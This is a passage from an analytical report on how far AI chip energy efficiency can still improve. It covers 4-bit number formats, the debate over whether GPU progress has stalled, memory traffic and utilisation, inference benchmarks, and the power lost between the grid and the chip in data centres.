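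*Defying Moore* argues for redesigning the whole chip. In simulations, a 12-nanometre design called Galileo ran AI workloads faster than both the 7-nanometre A100 and the 5-nanometre H100. It is built from repeated tiles, each with its own processor core and a share of the memory, and small programmable cores send data to the tiles that need it before the tiles request it. It also omits features that GPUs keep for other purposes, such as 64-bit arithmetic. The result suggests that GPUs still waste many of their transistors when running neural networks. But Galileo's advantage over real chips has been shown only in simulation and only for speed, and a specialised design can remove a given overhead only once.

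Past progress is therefore a poor guide to how the industry might approach the CMOS ceiling. Shorter numbers, matrix instructions and sparsity all reduce the number of transistor switches needed for each useful result. The 207-fold headroom assumes constant precision, and at the midpoints of the CMOS model, nearly all of it would have to come from cutting the energy per switch about 130-fold. Only the manufacturing process and lower voltages reduce that energy. If the process kept contributing a threefold gain every 12 years, and all of it went into saving energy, a 130-fold reduction would take about 53 years.

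### Training and running models with 4-bit numbers

The 4-bit ceiling matters for AI only if models can work with such short numbers. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they mostly can. Much of it comes from Nvidia, which sells the hardware. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a post on Nvidia's research site, brings this evidence together.

An FP4 number can take only 15 values: zero, and 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 with either sign. To represent the much wider range of values in a neural network, the software divides the numbers into small blocks and stores a scaling factor with each block. If one block contains an unusually large number, only the other numbers in that block lose accuracy.

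Two versions of this scheme are in use. MXFP4, an open industry standard, gives each block of 32 numbers a scaling factor that must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and a more exact 8-bit factor, plus one overall factor for the whole array. Including the scaling factors, MXFP4 takes about 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 about 4.5. In a comparison that Huang and colleagues cite, a model trained with MXFP4 needed 36% more text than one trained with NVFP4 to reach the same loss (the measure of prediction error).

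Models lose little accuracy when developers convert them to a lower-precision format after training. Converting DeepSeek-R1 from FP8 to NVFP4 lowered its score from 85 to 84 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and from 81 to 80 on the science test GPQA. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 89 to 91, presumably by chance. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, peak throughput was up to three times as high with NVFP4 as with FP8. That is more than the twofold gain in the B200's ratings but less than the fourfold gain implied by the square rule.

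Training is harder to do at low precision, because it adds up many tiny corrections that rounding can wipe out. Huang and colleagues report that pretraining the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was 1.9 times as fast with NVFP4 as with FP8. One NVFP4 training method switches to a 16-bit format for the last part of the run, and the model then reaches the same loss as with 16-bit training throughout.

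Developers now design large models to use 4-bit numbers. DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses FP4 for its "expert" weights (the parts of the network that it switches on selectively) and FP8 for most of the rest. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use MXFP4 for their expert weights, which make up over 90% of their parameters, so the 120-billion-parameter version fits on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. Both companies apply the 4-bit rounding during training so that the model learns to tolerate it.

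The use of 4-bit formats is less established for attention, the step in which a model compares each piece of its input with the others. Attention produces many probabilities close to zero, and a simple 4-bit scale has too few values to represent the differences between them well. SageAttention3 stretches the probabilities to fill the available range before rounding. This raises their similarity to the exact values from 93.3% to 99.5%, and the method runs about five times as fast as the best 16-bit alternative on an RTX 5090. Huang and colleagues still consider 4-bit attention riskier than 4-bit matrix multiplication elsewhere in the model.

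The saving for a complete application can be much smaller than the ratings suggest. NVFP4 allows up to four times as many matrix operations per second as a 16-bit format, but it raised the output of LongLive-2.0, a video generator from the same group, by only 29%, from 24.8 to 32 frames per second. Other steps also take time, and the chip has to convert numbers to 4 bits before multiplying them. In training, NVFP4 cut the time per step from about 1,200 to 640 seconds.

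Below 4 bits, Huang and colleagues' examples are about storage. KVQuant compresses a language model's record of its earlier input, the KV cache, to about 3 bits per number with little loss of accuracy. Quant VideoGen goes down to 2 bits for video models and makes the cache up to seven times smaller. Nvidia's chips have no circuits for computing directly with 2-bit numbers, so software has to expand them first. These methods therefore save memory and data traffic, but not arithmetic. Scaling factors also take up a larger share of the space as precision falls. With NVFP4's block size, a 2-bit format would need about 2.5 bits per number, so halving the precision would cut memory use by a factor of only 1.8.

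### Dettmers's argument that GPUs have stopped improving

In December 2025, Tim Dettmers argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that hardware progress might already be nearly over if the largest savings of the past decade cannot be repeated. Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, had earlier developed widely used methods for running models at low precision.

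Dettmers thinks that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that chipmakers have since relied on features they can add only once. These are 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, circuits that copy blocks of data without occupying the rest of the chip, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. His research on which formats give the best accuracy for a given number of bits leads him to think that 4-bit formats are close to optimal. Any further change would save memory but slow computation, or the reverse.

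The argument behind this is that smaller transistors improve the efficiency of arithmetic much more than that of moving data, so memory takes up a growing share of each chip. Dettmers writes that a chip capable of 10 exaFLOP/s (10¹⁹ operations per second) would be easy to build, but memory could not supply it with data fast enough. He expects some further gains from better memory, packaging, and the way companies connect chips within a rack, but thinks the rack-level gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.

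Dally's breakdown supports the premise. Of the 5,000-fold gain, shorter numbers, matrix instructions and sparsity account for a factor of 800, and Dally agrees that the first two are largely exhausted. But the industry has relied on new features for more than a decade. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, reports Dally's view that every new processor needs "fresh ingredients", whereas engineers a generation ago could count on transistors getting smaller. Each ingredient works only once, but there may be more to find. Dettmers's case therefore also depends on his claim that the remaining ideas are few and closely related, which he supports mainly by analogy with other fields, such as physics.

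The date of 2018 is wrong for rated performance. The V100 of 2017 already had tensor cores and 16-bit arithmetic, the features Dettmers lists first, so comparing later chips with it at 16 bits excludes the gains from those features and from all shorter formats. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures, without the allowance for skipping zeros, computation per dollar doubled from the V100 to the A100 and doubled again to the H100 of 2022. That fourfold gain in five years is about 32% a year. Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar has grown faster since 2023, at 49% a year.

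From the H100 to the B200, memory bandwidth rose from 3 to 8 terabytes per second, a factor of 2.7, while rated speed at constant precision rose about 2.5-fold. The B200 is therefore no more short of data than the H100, which counters a possible objection from Dettmers that rated speed means little if memory cannot keep up.

### Fu's reply that existing chips are underused

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, answered Dettmers a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu mainly argued that advanced training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, reach only about 20% of the chips' rated speed, and that running the finished models often reaches less than 10%. Better software could therefore yield large gains on existing chips. Fu also pointed out that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, so their abilities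 were a poor guide to what the newest chips and clusters would make possible.

Much of Dettmers's argument still holds after Fu's reply. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would increase speed fivefold and energy efficiency by less, and developers could do it only once. Low utilisation can also support Dettmers's argument if the chips are idle because they are waiting for data. When the two discussed their essays in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again stressed memory movement, while Fu stressed what better software could recover. Fu also said that AI agents had become useful for writing such software, which could make the improvements cheaper to obtain.

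Evidence from 2026 favours Fu over Dettmers on how long new hardware features take to produce gains. Dettmers counted 4-bit arithmetic among the features already used up, since the circuits had been on the market since Blackwell, while Fu listed 4-bit training among the gains still to come. By June 2026, Huang and colleagues had reported a nearly twofold speedup in pretraining and a 1.6-trillion-parameter model with 4-bit experts, both made possible by better methods for using the format.

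Newer hardware gives some support to each of them. Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, moves to a 3-nanometre process and puts the networking circuits on separate small chips, which frees space on the main ones for arithmetic. Dettmers mentioned such chiplets only as a way to improve manufacturing yield and cost, so his list left out this source of speed. But a 3-nanometre process saves little energy over a 5-nanometre one, if the scaling figures in *Defying Moore* are right. It fits about 1.6 times as many circuits into the same area, and most of the added circuits will need extra power unless designers find savings elsewhere.

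## Memory traffic and the gap between rated and delivered performance

A chip reaches its rated FLOP/s only if its arithmetic circuits always have numbers to work on. Fetching a number from memory outside the chip takes far more energy than multiplying it, so energy efficiency depends heavily on how many times the chip uses each number it fetches. A limit that counts only arithmetic therefore overstates what a real workload could achieve, by an amount that ranges from slight to enormous depending on the workload.

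### The energy needed to move a number

The table compares the energy needed for arithmetic with the energy needed to move one bit. The 45-nanometre figures are widely used textbook values from the mid-2010s. Ho and colleagues collected the 2023 figures from various recent hardware. A picojoule (pJ) is 1,000 femtojoules.

| Event | Energy | Date and process |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit multiplication | 1.1 pJ | Mid-2010s, 45 nm |
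| Reading one bit from a large on-chip cache | 1.6 pJ | Mid-2010s, 45 nm |
| Reading one bit from external memory | 20–40 pJ | Mid-2010s, 45 nm |
| 16-bit floating-point operation | 0.15 pJ | 2023, mixed processes |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 pJ | 2023, mixed processes |
| Reading one bit from external memory | 5 pJ | 2023, mixed processes |
| 16-bit operation, including everything else the chip does | 0.7 pJ | H100 (2022), 5 nm |
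| 4-bit operation | 0.01 pJ | Nvidia test chip (2023), 5 nm |

By the 2023 figures, fetching one 16-bit number from external memory takes 80 picojoules, enough energy for about 530 operations on 16-bit numbers. Chen and colleagues write that computing systems now use more energy to move data than to compute with it.

Between the two sets of figures, arithmetic became about seven times as efficient and external memory four to eight times as efficient. Much of the saving in memory probably came from switching to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor. HBM uses about a quarter as much energy per access as the plug-in memory modules in an ordinary server. AI chips already use HBM, so they cannot gain from that switch again.

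Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than computing speed on some chips. Google's TPU v7 performs 50 times as many 16-bit operations per second as its TPU v2, but its memory bandwidth is only 12 times as high. To keep the TPU v7 busy, a program has to perform about 310 operations for each byte it fetches from memory, compared with 77 on the TPU v2 and about 330 on the H100.

### Adding memory to the calculation

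A more realistic estimate of efficiency includes the external memory traffic:

energy per useful operation = arithmetic energy + (bits moved per operation × energy per bit)

For the H100, the arithmetic term is about 700 femtojoules, and each bit from external memory adds 5,000 femtojoules. The 700 femtojoules already include data movement within the chip and possibly some external memory traffic, which would then be counted twice. Any double counting is small, because memory running at its full 3 terabytes per second would use only about 120 of the chip's 700 watts.

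Training makes heavy use of each number. Developers process large batches of text at once, which lets the chip multiply large matrices. Multiplying two matrices of 1,500 by 1,500 numbers takes 2 × 1,500³, or 6.75 billion, operations. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves 3 × 1,500², or 6.75 million, numbers. Each number therefore serves 1,000 operations, and at 16 bits per number the traffic is 0.016 bits per operation:

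700 fJ + 0.016 × 5,000 fJ = 780 fJ

Generating text for a single user is very different. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch every weight that the model uses. Each weight then takes part in just one multiplication and one addition. That comes to 8 bits per operation:

700 fJ + 8 × 5,000 fJ = 40,700 fJ

An operation now takes 58 times as much energy as the chip's ratings imply, and memory accounts for 98% of that energy. At 3 terabytes per second, memory can supply data for only about 3 × 10¹² operations per second on this task, or 0.3% of the chip's rating. The real energy per operation would be even higher, because the chip leaks current and runs its clocks while it waits for data.

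If the arithmetic term improves by the full 207-fold that Ho and colleagues estimate, to 3.4 femtojoules, the overall gain depends on how much memory also improves.

| Improvement in memory energy | Overall gain, training | Overall gain, text for one user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 times | 1.02 times |
| 3 times | 26 times | 3.1 times |
| 10 times | 69 times | 10.2 times |
| 207 times | 207 times | 207 times |

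Training achieves about an eighth of the 207-fold gain if memory improves threefold, and a third if memory improves tenfold. Text generation for one user improves only by the same factor as memory. These estimates are optimistic because they also depend on data movement within the chip becoming 207 times as efficient.

Using each number in more operations would reduce the problem. On today's H100, memory and arithmetic use equal energy when each 16-bit number is used in about 114 operations. If arithmetic reached its ceiling, keeping them equal would require about 24,000 operations per number. Larger matrices allow more reuse, but the space they take up grows with the square of their width. Going from 1,000 operations per number to 24,000 would therefore take about 560 times as much on-chip memory, and on-chip memory cells are shrinking more slowly than logic.

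Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 also makes text generation for one user almost four times as efficient, though developers have already achieved much of that gain.

### Putting memory on top of the processor

Chen and colleagues want chipmakers to stack layers of memory and logic directly on top of each other. In current AI chips the HBM is next to the processor, so data travels sideways and enters through the processor's edges. Putting memory on top would shorten the path and allow connections across the whole surface, which would raise bandwidth and save energy.

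If reading a bit from stacked memory took 600 femtojoules, as much as sending one across a chip takes now, text generation for one user would be about 7.4 times as energy-efficient with today's arithmetic, but training would be only 10% more efficient. The 600-femtojoule figure is optimistic because reading the memory cells themselves also takes energy. If arithmetic reached its efficiency ceiling as well, the total gains would be 8.5-fold for single-user text generation and 60-fold for training.

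Heat is the main obstacle to stacking memory on top of a processor. A processor that draws 700 watts or more would warm the memory above it, and DRAM loses its stored charge faster when it is hot. A fault in one layer can also make the whole stack useless.

Some companies avoid external memory altogether. Groq's chips keep the model's weights in on-chip memory, which they read at 150 terabytes per second, almost 19 times the memory bandwidth of a B200. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license the technology. But on-chip memory takes up much more area per bit than DRAM, so a large model needs many of these chips, and data has to travel between them.

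### Utilisation in training and inference

Utilisation is the number of useful operations a chip performs per second divided by the number it is rated to perform. Developers usually count only the operations that the model's mathematics requires, so repeated work doesn't raise utilisation.

Well-run training usually reaches 35% to 50% of a chip's rated performance. Meta reported 38% to 43% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reports more than 50% on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. These figures are about twice the 20% that Fu gave for newer training runs.

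Part of the difference may come from the choice of rating. On an H100, 400 trillion useful operations per second is 40% of the 16-bit rating but 20% of the 8-bit one. A developer who switches to shorter numbers can therefore train faster even as utilisation falls. Many newer models also send each token to only a few of their "experts", so each weight is used for fewer tokens.

Fu estimates that utilisation is often below 10% during inference, the running of finished models. Utilisation depends mainly on how many users the chip serves at once. Tom's Hardware explains that serving many users together raises each GPU's output because matrix multiplications work best on large batches. The chip can then fetch a weight once and use it for everyone in the batch.

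Results for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin NVL72, a system that links 72 chips, show how large the effect is. MLCommons, the group behind the MLPerf benchmarks, published them in November 2026. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) gives the following figures. The last column is the time within which 90% of requests received their first token.

| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second per user | Wait for first token |
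|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 s |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 s |

With 1,536 requests instead of five, or 307 times as many, total output was only 61 times as high. One likely reason is that the chip has to read a separate KV cache for each conversation. Each user also got text at a fifth of the speed and waited much longer for it to start.

An operator who wants quick responses therefore has to accept low utilisation. Nexithon Technologies recommends judging systems by their goodput, the number of requests per second that finish within set time limits. Beyond a certain load, goodput falls even though total output is still rising.

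### How much better software could recover

If utilisation is u, better software can raise the rate of useful operations by at most a factor of 1/u, and the energy saving is smaller. The last column assumes, for illustration, that a chip waiting for data draws 40% of its full power.

| Utilisation | Largest possible gain in speed | Largest possible gain in operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 4.6 times |
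| 20% | 5 times | 2.6 times |
| 40% | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times |

Memory traffic often prevents software from reaching a chip's rated performance. To keep its arithmetic circuits busy, an H100 has to perform about 670 operations on each 16-bit number it reads from memory. If 100 users share each weight, it performs only 200 operations per weight, which limits utilisation to 30%, and reading the KV caches lowers that limit further. Software running at 10% utilisation could then become at most three times as fast, rather than the ten times that full utilisation would allow.

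Even a fivefold gain in speed would equal slightly less than five years of chip improvement at 40% a year, and developers could make it only once. Raising a training run's utilisation from 40% to 100% would get 2.5 times as much computation from every later chip as well, but it would not change the physical limits on how far those chips can improve.

Recent results suggest that inference could run much faster on existing chips. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, on the same B200 chips. That beat every comparable published result for the newer GB300. If the work per token stayed the same, vLLM was using at most a third of what the chips could deliver.

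Nvidia used software to improve its MLPerf results by up to 1.6 times between two rounds (HardverFokusz.hu, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, 2026). *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports a fourfold gain in performance per watt on the GB200, also from software. These companies chose which results to publish, and "up to" figures come from the most favourable test. The academic system TaiChi, which divides chips more flexibly between reading input and writing output, achieved up to 40% more goodput than the best existing methods.

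Software can also reduce the amount of work required, and the limit of 1/u doesn't apply to that. WEKA, which sells data storage, and the cloud company Nebius tested eight B300 chips on recorded coding sessions, with 512 sessions active at a time. When the system kept its caches only in HBM, it ran out of room, and 60% of its input processing was spent on text it had already processed. Adding shared flash storage for the caches raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. Removing the repetition alone would speed up input processing at most 2.5-fold, so some of the gain must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from shorter queues.

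### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

FLOP/s is a poor guide to inference because inference performance can improve much more between chips than their raw speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI therefore published the Inference Performance Index in November 2026, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index estimates how much of a fixed set of agentic workloads a chip could handle, relative to a GB300. In these workloads, a model carries out a long task in many steps, such as writing and testing a program.

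Comparisons between chips show how much weight memory and communication have in the Index. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s, so factors other than 8-bit speed contribute another tenfold. In the Index, GB300s in groups of 72 also have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s in groups of eight. Both use the same silicon, so this difference comes from the connections. If the 25-fold figure is for groups of 72, larger groups explain a factor of about 1.9 of the tenfold difference, and memory and other differences explain the remaining factor of about five.

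Memory capacity can have such a large effect because the model's weights take up a fixed amount of it. If a model has 500 gigabytes of weights, eight H100s with 640 gigabytes of memory have 17.5 gigabytes per chip left for users' caches. A group of 72 GB300s has about 20,700 gigabytes, which leaves 281 gigabytes per chip. Each GB300 therefore has 16 times as much room for caches as an H100, with 3.6 times as much memory. This lets it serve far more users at once and perform more operations with each weight it fetches.

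Agents increase this advantage because their histories are long and they reuse them at every step. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes agentic inference as a problem for the whole system, since operators have to send each request to the chips that hold the right cache or move the cache to other chips, and shift long histories to slower memory when HBM is full.

A GB300 has ten times the inference capacity of an H100 per rated operation. Because the GB300 can't exceed 100% utilisation, the H100 must be below 10% on these workloads, unless it does more work per token, for instance by recomputing lost caches. This agrees with Fu's estimate. The tenfold gain therefore comes mostly from using a larger share of rated speed than the H100 could.

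Benchmarks support a gain of roughly this size. AA-AgentPerf replays recorded coding sessions and measures how many agents a system can serve within set limits on speed and delay. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, reports the number per megawatt of measured power as its main result. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200, a ratio of 24. Per chip, the figures are 57.5 and 1.4, a ratio of 41. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. The GB300 is 2.5 times as fast as either at 8 bits and draws up to 1,400 watts instead of 700, so its rated 8-bit FLOP/J is only about 25% higher.

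Ratios like these depend heavily on the model and on the speed each user gets. According to NVIDIA, the GB300 delivers up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and up to 80 times on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. A larger model leaves the older system less room for caches, which probably explains much of the difference. On Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* finds that the B300 delivers 12 times the H100's throughput per dollar. Part of that gain comes from the number format, because the B300 used 4-bit numbers in the test and the H100 used 8-bit numbers.

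The choice of speed per user can matter even more. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt when each user gets 160 tokens per second. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Vera Rubin was only 95% faster than the GB300 in MLPerf. The tests used different workloads and measures, but the GB300 can also presumably serve very few users at 160 tokens per second, which makes Nvidia's ratio very large. Neither result measures progress towards the ceiling on FLOP/J.

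### Why agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the Index with estimates of chip sales and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The growth in rated capacity was not unusual. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives average growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and its *AI chips* gives growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 in the computing power sold each quarter.

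The additional growth came largely from newer chips with a better balance between arithmetic, memory and communication. A simplified calculation with only two types of chip shows how this can happen. Let an H100 provide 1 unit of inference capacity per rated operation and a GB300 provide 10. If GB300s make up 38% of the world's rated computation at the start of the year and account for all of the 2.6-fold growth, they make up 76% at the end. Average capacity per rated operation then rises from 4.4 to 7.9 units, or by a factor of about 1.8:

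2.6 × 1.77 ≈ 4.6

In this example, replacing the remaining H100s would raise capacity per rated operation by only another 27%. After that, inference capacity would grow no faster than rated computation until chips with even better memory and connections arrived.

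## Power lost between the grid and the chip

A chip's FLOP/J counts only the electricity the chip consumes. A data centre also has to convert power to the right voltage, remove heat, and run the host processors, network switches and spare machines that support its accelerators (GPUs and similar AI chips). Only about half of the electricity from the grid reaches the accelerators. Better buildings and servers could recover some of the rest, but the possible gain is small compared with how much the chips could still improve.

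### From the grid to one volt

Electricity reaches a large data centre at thousands of volts, but the circuits on a chip run at about one volt. Every converter in between loses some energy as heat. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives typical losses for each stage. The last column of the table shows how much of one joule remains after each stage, using the middle of each range and ignoring cooling and other equipment.

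| Stage | Loss | Energy left from one joule |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution within the site | 2–3% | 0.975 J |
| Uninterruptible power supply, which bridges outages | 2–4% | 0.946 J |
| Power supply in the rack | 4–6% | 0.898 J |
| Voltage regulators near the chip | 8–12% | 0.809 J |

Lossless conversion would therefore deliver about 1.24 times as much energy to the chips, a gain of 0.09 OOMs.

Some converters on the market are already more efficient. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues, 2026) combines manufacturers' efficiency curves for the path from 240 volts AC to the 1-volt supply at the chip. At a steady load, 91% of the energy gets through, compared with about 86% for the last two stages in the table. Real AI loads fluctuate because GPUs draw less power while they wait to exchange data, and converters are less efficient at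 low load. When the load alternates every half second between 5,000 and 510 watts, the overall efficiency falls to 89.5%, so smoothing the load perfectly would save less than 2% of the energy.

NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft are developing a system that distributes power at 800 volts DC and so needs fewer conversion steps. NVIDIA expects it to improve end-to-end efficiency by up to 5%, or 0.02 OOMs. A later version would convert the medium-voltage supply directly to 800 volts DC. StorageReview reports that this version is planned for 2029.

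### Power usage effectiveness

Operators usually report a building's overhead as its power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = energy used by the whole facility ÷ energy used by the computing equipment

At a PUE of 1.1, a data center uses 0.1 joules on cooling, power distribution and other building services for every joule its computing equipment uses. The lowest possible PUE is 1.0, as Koomey notes in *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*. Eliminating this overhead would therefore improve the site's energy efficiency by at most a factor of 1.1, or 0.04 OOMs.

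The industry's average PUE is much worse than 1.1. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.52, or 1.45 for the largest site run by each respondent's organisation. These averages count a small old site as heavily as a large new one. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) weights sites by capacity and gets 1.36. AI data centres tend to be newer, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites an average of 1.14 for specialised AI facilities in the United States in 2023. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives 1.09 for its whole fleet and 1.04 for its best campus, in Lancaster, Ohio.

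| Data centres | PUE | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Industry average, per site | 1.52 | 0.18 OOMs |
| Industry average, weighted by capacity | 1.36 | 0.13 OOMs |
| Specialised US AI facilities, 2023 | 1.14 | 0.06 OOMs |
| Google's fleet | 1.09 | 0.04 OOMs |
| Google's best campus | 1.04 | 0.02 OOMs |

Operators have already made most of the easy savings. Average PUE fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014, according to Donnellan and colleagues, as operators stopped hot and cold air from mixing and let their machine rooms run warmer. It has taken another 12 years to reach 1.52, mainly by building new sites. Climate also affects PUE. Google's campus in Storey County, Nevada, had a PUE of 1.09 in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.22 in the third.

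PUE already includes losses in site distribution and the uninterruptible power supply, so Mughees and colleagues warn against counting them again. The warning doesn't apply to losses in the rack's power supplies and voltage regulators, because PUE counts those as energy used for computing.

### What PUE leaves out

PUE counts everything inside a server as computing equipment, including its fans and power supply. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Is Power Usage Effectiveness (PUE) In Data Centers?* calls this a loophole, since an operator can have an excellent PUE and still waste a lot of power inside the racks.

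PUE can get worse even when a site becomes more efficient. Suppose the computing equipment draws 100 kilowatts, including 10 for server fans, and the rest of the building draws another 10. The PUE is 1.10. If liquid cooling cut fan power to 3 kilowatts and changed nothing else, total power would fall from 110 to 103 kilowatts, but the PUE would rise to 1.11. When *Cooling Matters* (2025) compared two servers with eight H100s each, the liquid-cooled one needed four fans instead of eight.

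Mission Critical describes a version of PUE for the equipment itself, called ITUE, which divides the energy supplied to the equipment by the energy that reaches the electronic components. Multiplying ITUE by PUE gives total power usage effectiveness (TUE). Typical losses in the rack's power supplies and regulators make ITUE at least 1.17, so a site with a PUE of 1.1 would have a TUE of about 1.29 before counting fans.

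### Host processors, switches and networks

Neither metric separates accelerators from the other electronics around them. A more detailed breakdown is available for a Meta cluster of 83,000 GB200 GPUs, which Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe. This is the power budget for one rack of 36 GPUs:

| Component | Power | Share of rack power |
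|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their memory | 34.6 kW | 62% |
| Switch chips that link the GPUs | 9.4 kW | 17% |
| Host processors and their memory | 3.6 kW | 6% |
| Losses in the power supplies | 2.2 kW | 4% |
| Fans | 0.3 kW | 0.5% |
| Network cards, optics, storage and the rest | 5.9 kW | 10.5% |

Fans use little power here because liquid cools the GPUs. But the site has no chilled-water supply for the racks, so separate units next to them transfer the heat to the air and add about 3%. Outside the racks, the switches that connect GPUs across the site use 8–9% of the total, and servers for storage and data preparation use about 10%.

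At Meta's planned limit of 960 watts each, the site's 83,000 GPUs would draw 80 megawatts. Meta planned to load each of the site's 60 main switchboards with 2.7 megawatts of computing equipment and 0.3 megawatts of cooling. The GPUs would account for about 49% of the computing equipment's power and 44% of the total.

Meta limited the GPUs to 960 watts, although they can use 1,200. Lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts cuts power by 17% but performance by only 5%, which leaves power for more GPUs. Meta projected that the 960-watt limit would give the cluster about 11% more total throughput than a 1,200-watt limit.

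Some of the power that reaches the GPUs does no useful work. When thousands of GPUs pause together to exchange data, the site's power draw drops suddenly, which can disturb the grid. Meta's software fills these pauses with dummy calculations that can draw almost 800 watts per GPU. That energy counts as computing in the site's PUE.

Sites also fail to use all the power available to them. Uneven placement of racks can leave 5–10% of Meta's power capacity unused at switchboards that are not fully loaded. This wastes no energy, but it reduces the computation that a grid connection of a given size can support. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* describes power-management software that fits up to 40% more GPUs within the same power limit. This mainly increases capacity, so it would not raise FLOP/J by 40%.

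### Google's measurement of a Gemini prompt

Google has measured the overheads of its Gemini assistant in daily use. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified every model behind the assistant, including the small ones that classify and route prompts, and the machines that ran them. They measured power at the machines' power supplies, added the energy used during idle time and the building's overhead, and divided the total by the number of prompts.

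The result for May 2025 was 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt. This figure is the average energy per prompt of a single model, the one that served the middle prompt when the models were ranked by that average.

| Part of the system | Energy per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
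| Building overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

The total energy used to serve a text prompt is about 1.7 times what the working accelerators use. Counting only the accelerators, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, gave 0.10 watt-hours. The broader measurement excludes training and users' own devices. It also excludes the data-centre network, whose energy use Elsworth and colleagues considered negligible for a text prompt.

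Google's energy use per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of the machines. Together these give a factor of 32, so nearly the whole fall came from software and operations. Models account for about 90% of it on a logarithmic scale. Google's fleet PUE stayed at 1.09 to 1.10 throughout, so changes to the buildings cut energy per prompt by 1% at most.

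This was a gain of 1.5 OOMs in energy per prompt, but we can infer little about FLOP/J from figures for energy per task. Google still cited the result in 2026, describing it as a snapshot that could change with new models and user behaviour.

Elsworth and colleagues state that Google's data centres deliver over six times as much computing power per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier. This figure is a better guide to hardware. It amounts to a gain of about 43% a year, close to the trend for AI chips.

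### Computation per joule from the grid

The overheads combine into one formula:

computation per grid joule = chip FLOP/J × accelerators' share of equipment power ÷ PUE

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that a system of H100s needs 2.03 times the power of its GPUs alone, based on the specifications of an Nvidia server. The accelerators' share is then 49%. At a PUE of 1.14, an H100 working at its rated speed gives

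1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J × 0.49 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 6.0 × 10¹¹ FLOP per grid joule

or 43% of the chip's own figure. (Low utilisation would reduce it further.) The chip's 700 watts probably include the losses in its voltage regulators, so the formula should not subtract them again. Meta's rack budget seems to work the same way, listing regulator losses separately only for other components.

The table repeats the calculation for other sites. The last two columns give the gain if accelerators used all of the site's power.

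| Site | Accelerators' share | PUE | Share of each grid joule | Largest gain | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers, industry-average building | 49% | 1.52 | 32% | 3.1 times | 0.49 |
| H100 servers, AI facility of 2023 | 49% | 1.14 | 43% | 2.3 times | 0.36 |
| Meta's GB200 cluster, as planned | 49% | 1.11 | 44% | 2.3 times | 0.35 |
| Google's machines for Gemini | 64% | 1.09 | 58% | 1.7 times | 0.24 |

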